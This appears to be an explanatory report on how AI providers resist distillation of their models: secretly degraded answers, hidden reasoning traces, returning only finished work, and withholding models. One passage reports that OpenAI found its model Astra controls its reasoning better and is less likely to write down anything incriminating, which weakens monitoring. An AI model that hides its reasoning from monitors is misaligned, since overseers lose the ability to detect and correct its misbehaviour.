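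Critics felt that users should be told when a tool won't do what they asked, Fortune (2026) reported. Within days Anthropic gave in and apologized, admitting to WIRED that it had "made the wrong tradeoff". According to Fortune, Anthropic would now show users when a flagged request went to an older model, Opus 4.8, and give software developers a reason.

Only a tiny share of traffic was affected, but other customers lost trust too. Once a provider admits that it sometimes secretly spoils answers, any customer that gets a poor one has to wonder whether the model made a mistake or the provider did it on purpose. This could be dangerous for vetted customers, because a bank that used a secretly weakened model to search its systems for flaws might conclude that they were safe.

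A provider also has less reason to be secretive with vetted customers, because they can't easily switch accounts as a fraudster would. It can call them and ask for an explanation. Secretly altered answers are most useful against the anonymous accounts that vetting is supposed to keep out.

### What honest customers lose

Hiding a model's reasoning hurts every customer, including the great majority who would never distill anything. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that users pay for the reasoning tokens and need to read them. When an agent works by itself for hours, its reasoning often gives the first sign that it has gone wrong, and a customer who can't see the trace may find out only after the agent has deleted something important.

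OpenAI evidently agrees that full traces are useful for this. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra says that the company monitors everything its most capable models do internally, including their full reasoning. It also checks for misbehavior whenever customers' models use tools. This gives customers some protection, but they have to rely on OpenAI to notice the problem and act. The traces are also becoming less informative. OpenAI found that Astra has more control over its reasoning than its predecessor had, and is less likely to write down anything incriminating.

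Hiding raw reasoning has one benefit for customers. Javaheri and colleagues cite evidence that showing summaries instead prevents a model from revealing passwords or keys that appear in its reasoning.

Limiting what outputs reveal also creates practical problems for developers. Many agents shorten a long conversation by replacing old messages with a summary or trimming the results of earlier tool use. With OpenAI's new models, either change makes the system discard the reasoning that came after the edited part. The model then has to redo that reasoning, which costs more, takes longer and can lead to worse answers. Developers can avoid this by only adding to a conversation or by using OpenAI's own tool to shorten it, but some will have to redesign their software. Anthropic has also asked some of its developers to make changes.

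Another drawback is that some requests are wrongly blocked, and OpenAI's November report gave no figure for how often this happens. Toner describes the general problem as a trade-off between preventing misuse and making products easy to use. Vetting could ease that trade-off by letting a provider show full traces to a few customers with good reason to need them, such as a hospital that must be able to explain how an agent reached a decision. But those customers would then have the most valuable training data.

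### Returning finished work

A provider can withhold much more than the reasoning by running an agent on its own servers and delivering only the result, instead of letting a customer's software send prompts to the model. For example, a company would submit its codebase and get back a list of security flaws with a patch for each, but it would never see the agent's searches, failed attempts or tests.

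Showing customers only the final result could greatly reduce the text they receive from long tasks. If an agent used 10 million tokens to find a flaw and then wrote a 2,000-token patch, a customer who received only the patch would see about one five-thousandth of the text. A rival could still learn from the patch, but would have to work out for itself how to find such flaws.

A distiller could also use the patch for reinforcement learning, in which the student produces its own attempts, because a known flaw with a working fix makes a good practice task. Delivering only finished work therefore protects the teacher's methods better than its results. It helps least when the result is the text a distiller wants, such as a translation or a short piece of code, because the paying customer has to receive all of it.

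Customers would also have less control. They couldn't connect the model to their own tools or correct it partway through a task. They would also have to hand over their code, which a bank that insists on zero data retention might refuse to do.

### Keeping the model internal

If a developer gives no customer access to a model, no customer can distill it. A spy or a dishonest employee could still steal the weights or copy outputs, but the developer would no longer have to vet customers.

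Withholding a model extends the developer's lead only up to a point, however. Suppose a rival could match the model in $r$ months by itself, or $d$ months after release by using its outputs, where $d$ is smaller. If the developer keeps the model internal for $w$ months, the rival catches up after $r$ or $w + d$ months, whichever is shorter. With invented values of 12 months for $r$ and 6 for $d$, holding the model back for 3 months extends the lead from 6 months to 9. Holding it back for more than 6 months adds nothing further, because the rival would match the model by itself after 12 months anyway. If sceptics such as Lambert are right that distillation makes only a modest difference, $d$ is close to $r$ and the developer gains little by waiting.

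While a developer kept a model to itself, it would give up the revenue from selling access, and the public would lose whatever good the model could do. If Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview to itself, attackers might have found some software flaws before Project Glasswing's partners did. Outside researchers would also be unable to test the model, and customers might go to a competitor that had released one nearly as good.

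Few developers would keep a model's abilities entirely internal. They routinely use their strongest models to train cheaper ones, and selling a cheaper model would recover some of the revenue lost by withholding the strongest. But customers could save the cheaper model's answers, which would pass on some of what it had learned from the withheld model.
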